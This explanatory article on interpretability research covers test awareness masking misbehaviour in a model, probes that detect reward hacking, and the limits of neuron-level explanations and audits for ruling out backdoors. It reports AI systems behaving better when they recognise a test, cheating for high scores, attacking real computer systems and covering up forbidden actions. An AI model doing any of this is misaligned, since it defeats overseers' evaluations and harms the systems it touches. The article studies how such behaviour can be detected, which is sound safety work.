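Unspoken recognition of tests had already caused problems when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The model misbehaved in 0% of the existing tests, apparently because it had become better at recognizing them. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition, the rate of misbehavior rose to about 8%. Steering can have side effects, so the rate in real use may differ, but the increase showed that the 0% couldn't be trusted.

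Nanda and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team had by then stopped aiming to explain networks completely. They argue that the field's useful results have all come from a very incomplete understanding of networks. They also regret spending much of 2024 judging SAEs by how accurately and sparsely the SAEs reconstructed activations, because progress on those measures was little evidence of whether SAEs were useful.

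Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from that goal. On December 3, 2026, it announced that it was now concentrating on monitoring models for misbehaviour that doesn't appear in their text and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models generalize.

Lindsey attributes the change partly to the declining value of reading what models write. For example, Mythos 5.2 is skilled at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitoring activations could partly make up for this. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, and describes probes that detect the signal as the model works.

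The other main reason is a growing number of incidents in which Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. According to Lindsey, investigating them often requires finding out what the model was representing when it acted, or what in the situation influenced its decision. The team also wants to predict how a change in training will affect a model's later behaviour.

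### Finding one mechanism and ruling out others

Models tend to misbehave in unusual conditions, but researchers mostly test explanations on ordinary text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised this objection on the forum LessWrong shortly after Tigges and colleagues reported that most neurons have one main function. An explanation is valuable if it predicts what a model will do in new situations, and it should at least do so better than someone who simply reads the prompt. testingthewaters proposes testing the neuron descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely.

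Explanations of neurons may be unreliable. Shone and Dunlap list earlier objections to neurons, including a finding that a neuron's explanation can change with the dataset. The passages that agents wrote to activate particular neurons partly address this, but they test only what activates a neuron, and a jailbreak could also change which neurons matter.

Partial tools can be useful even if this problem isn't solved. An investigator who has the conversation in which a model attacked a computer system can study the activations from that conversation. Their explanation only has to hold there, and they can test it by changing the suspected cause and running the model again. A monitor that catches only some cheating is also worth having, as long as nobody treats a lack of alerts as proof of good behaviour.

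Vouching for a network is harder, because it requires showing that nothing else inside it would change its behaviour in use. For example, the 200-neuron circuit for choosing between "do" and "does" passed two tests, one that kept only the circuit and one that removed it, but both used sentences of a particular kind. Neither test would detect a mechanism that stays inactive on those sentences, even if one unusual phrase would activate it and reverse the model's answer.

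Such a mechanism can barely affect an average score even when it becomes active. Suppose one neuron matters for one token in ten million, and silencing it raises the loss on that token by 10, an enormous amount. The average loss rises by only 0.000001. When Tigges and colleagues silenced most neurons, the loss rose by the equivalent of 0.058 on a loss of 2. An explanation with that much error could leave out tens of thousands of such mechanisms. Most of the error probably comes from leaving out harmless details, but a reader can't tell from the score whether a backdoor is also missing.

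Ordinary testing has a similar limit. If a model misbehaves on a fraction p of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in n random requests is (1 − p)^n. For n = 3,000, this chance is still 5% when p is about 0.1%. A clean audit of 3,000 requests is therefore compatible with about 1,000 failures per million, and this estimate holds only if the audited requests resemble the real ones. A complete explanation of the model could remove this uncertainty by ruling out other causes, while a partial one can only add to the evidence.

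Partial explanations are therefore more useful for showing that a network can't be trusted than for showing that it can. If researchers confirm that a model has a mechanism for hiding some knowledge, they can reject the claim that it has unlearned that knowledge. Failing to find such a mechanism is weak evidence of unlearning until they know how often their tools miss one that exists. They can measure this by testing the tools on deliberately flawed models, ideally with one group planting the flaws and another searching for them. The test should also include some models without flaws to reveal false alarms. The measured rate would still apply only to the kinds of flaw that the first group thought to plant.
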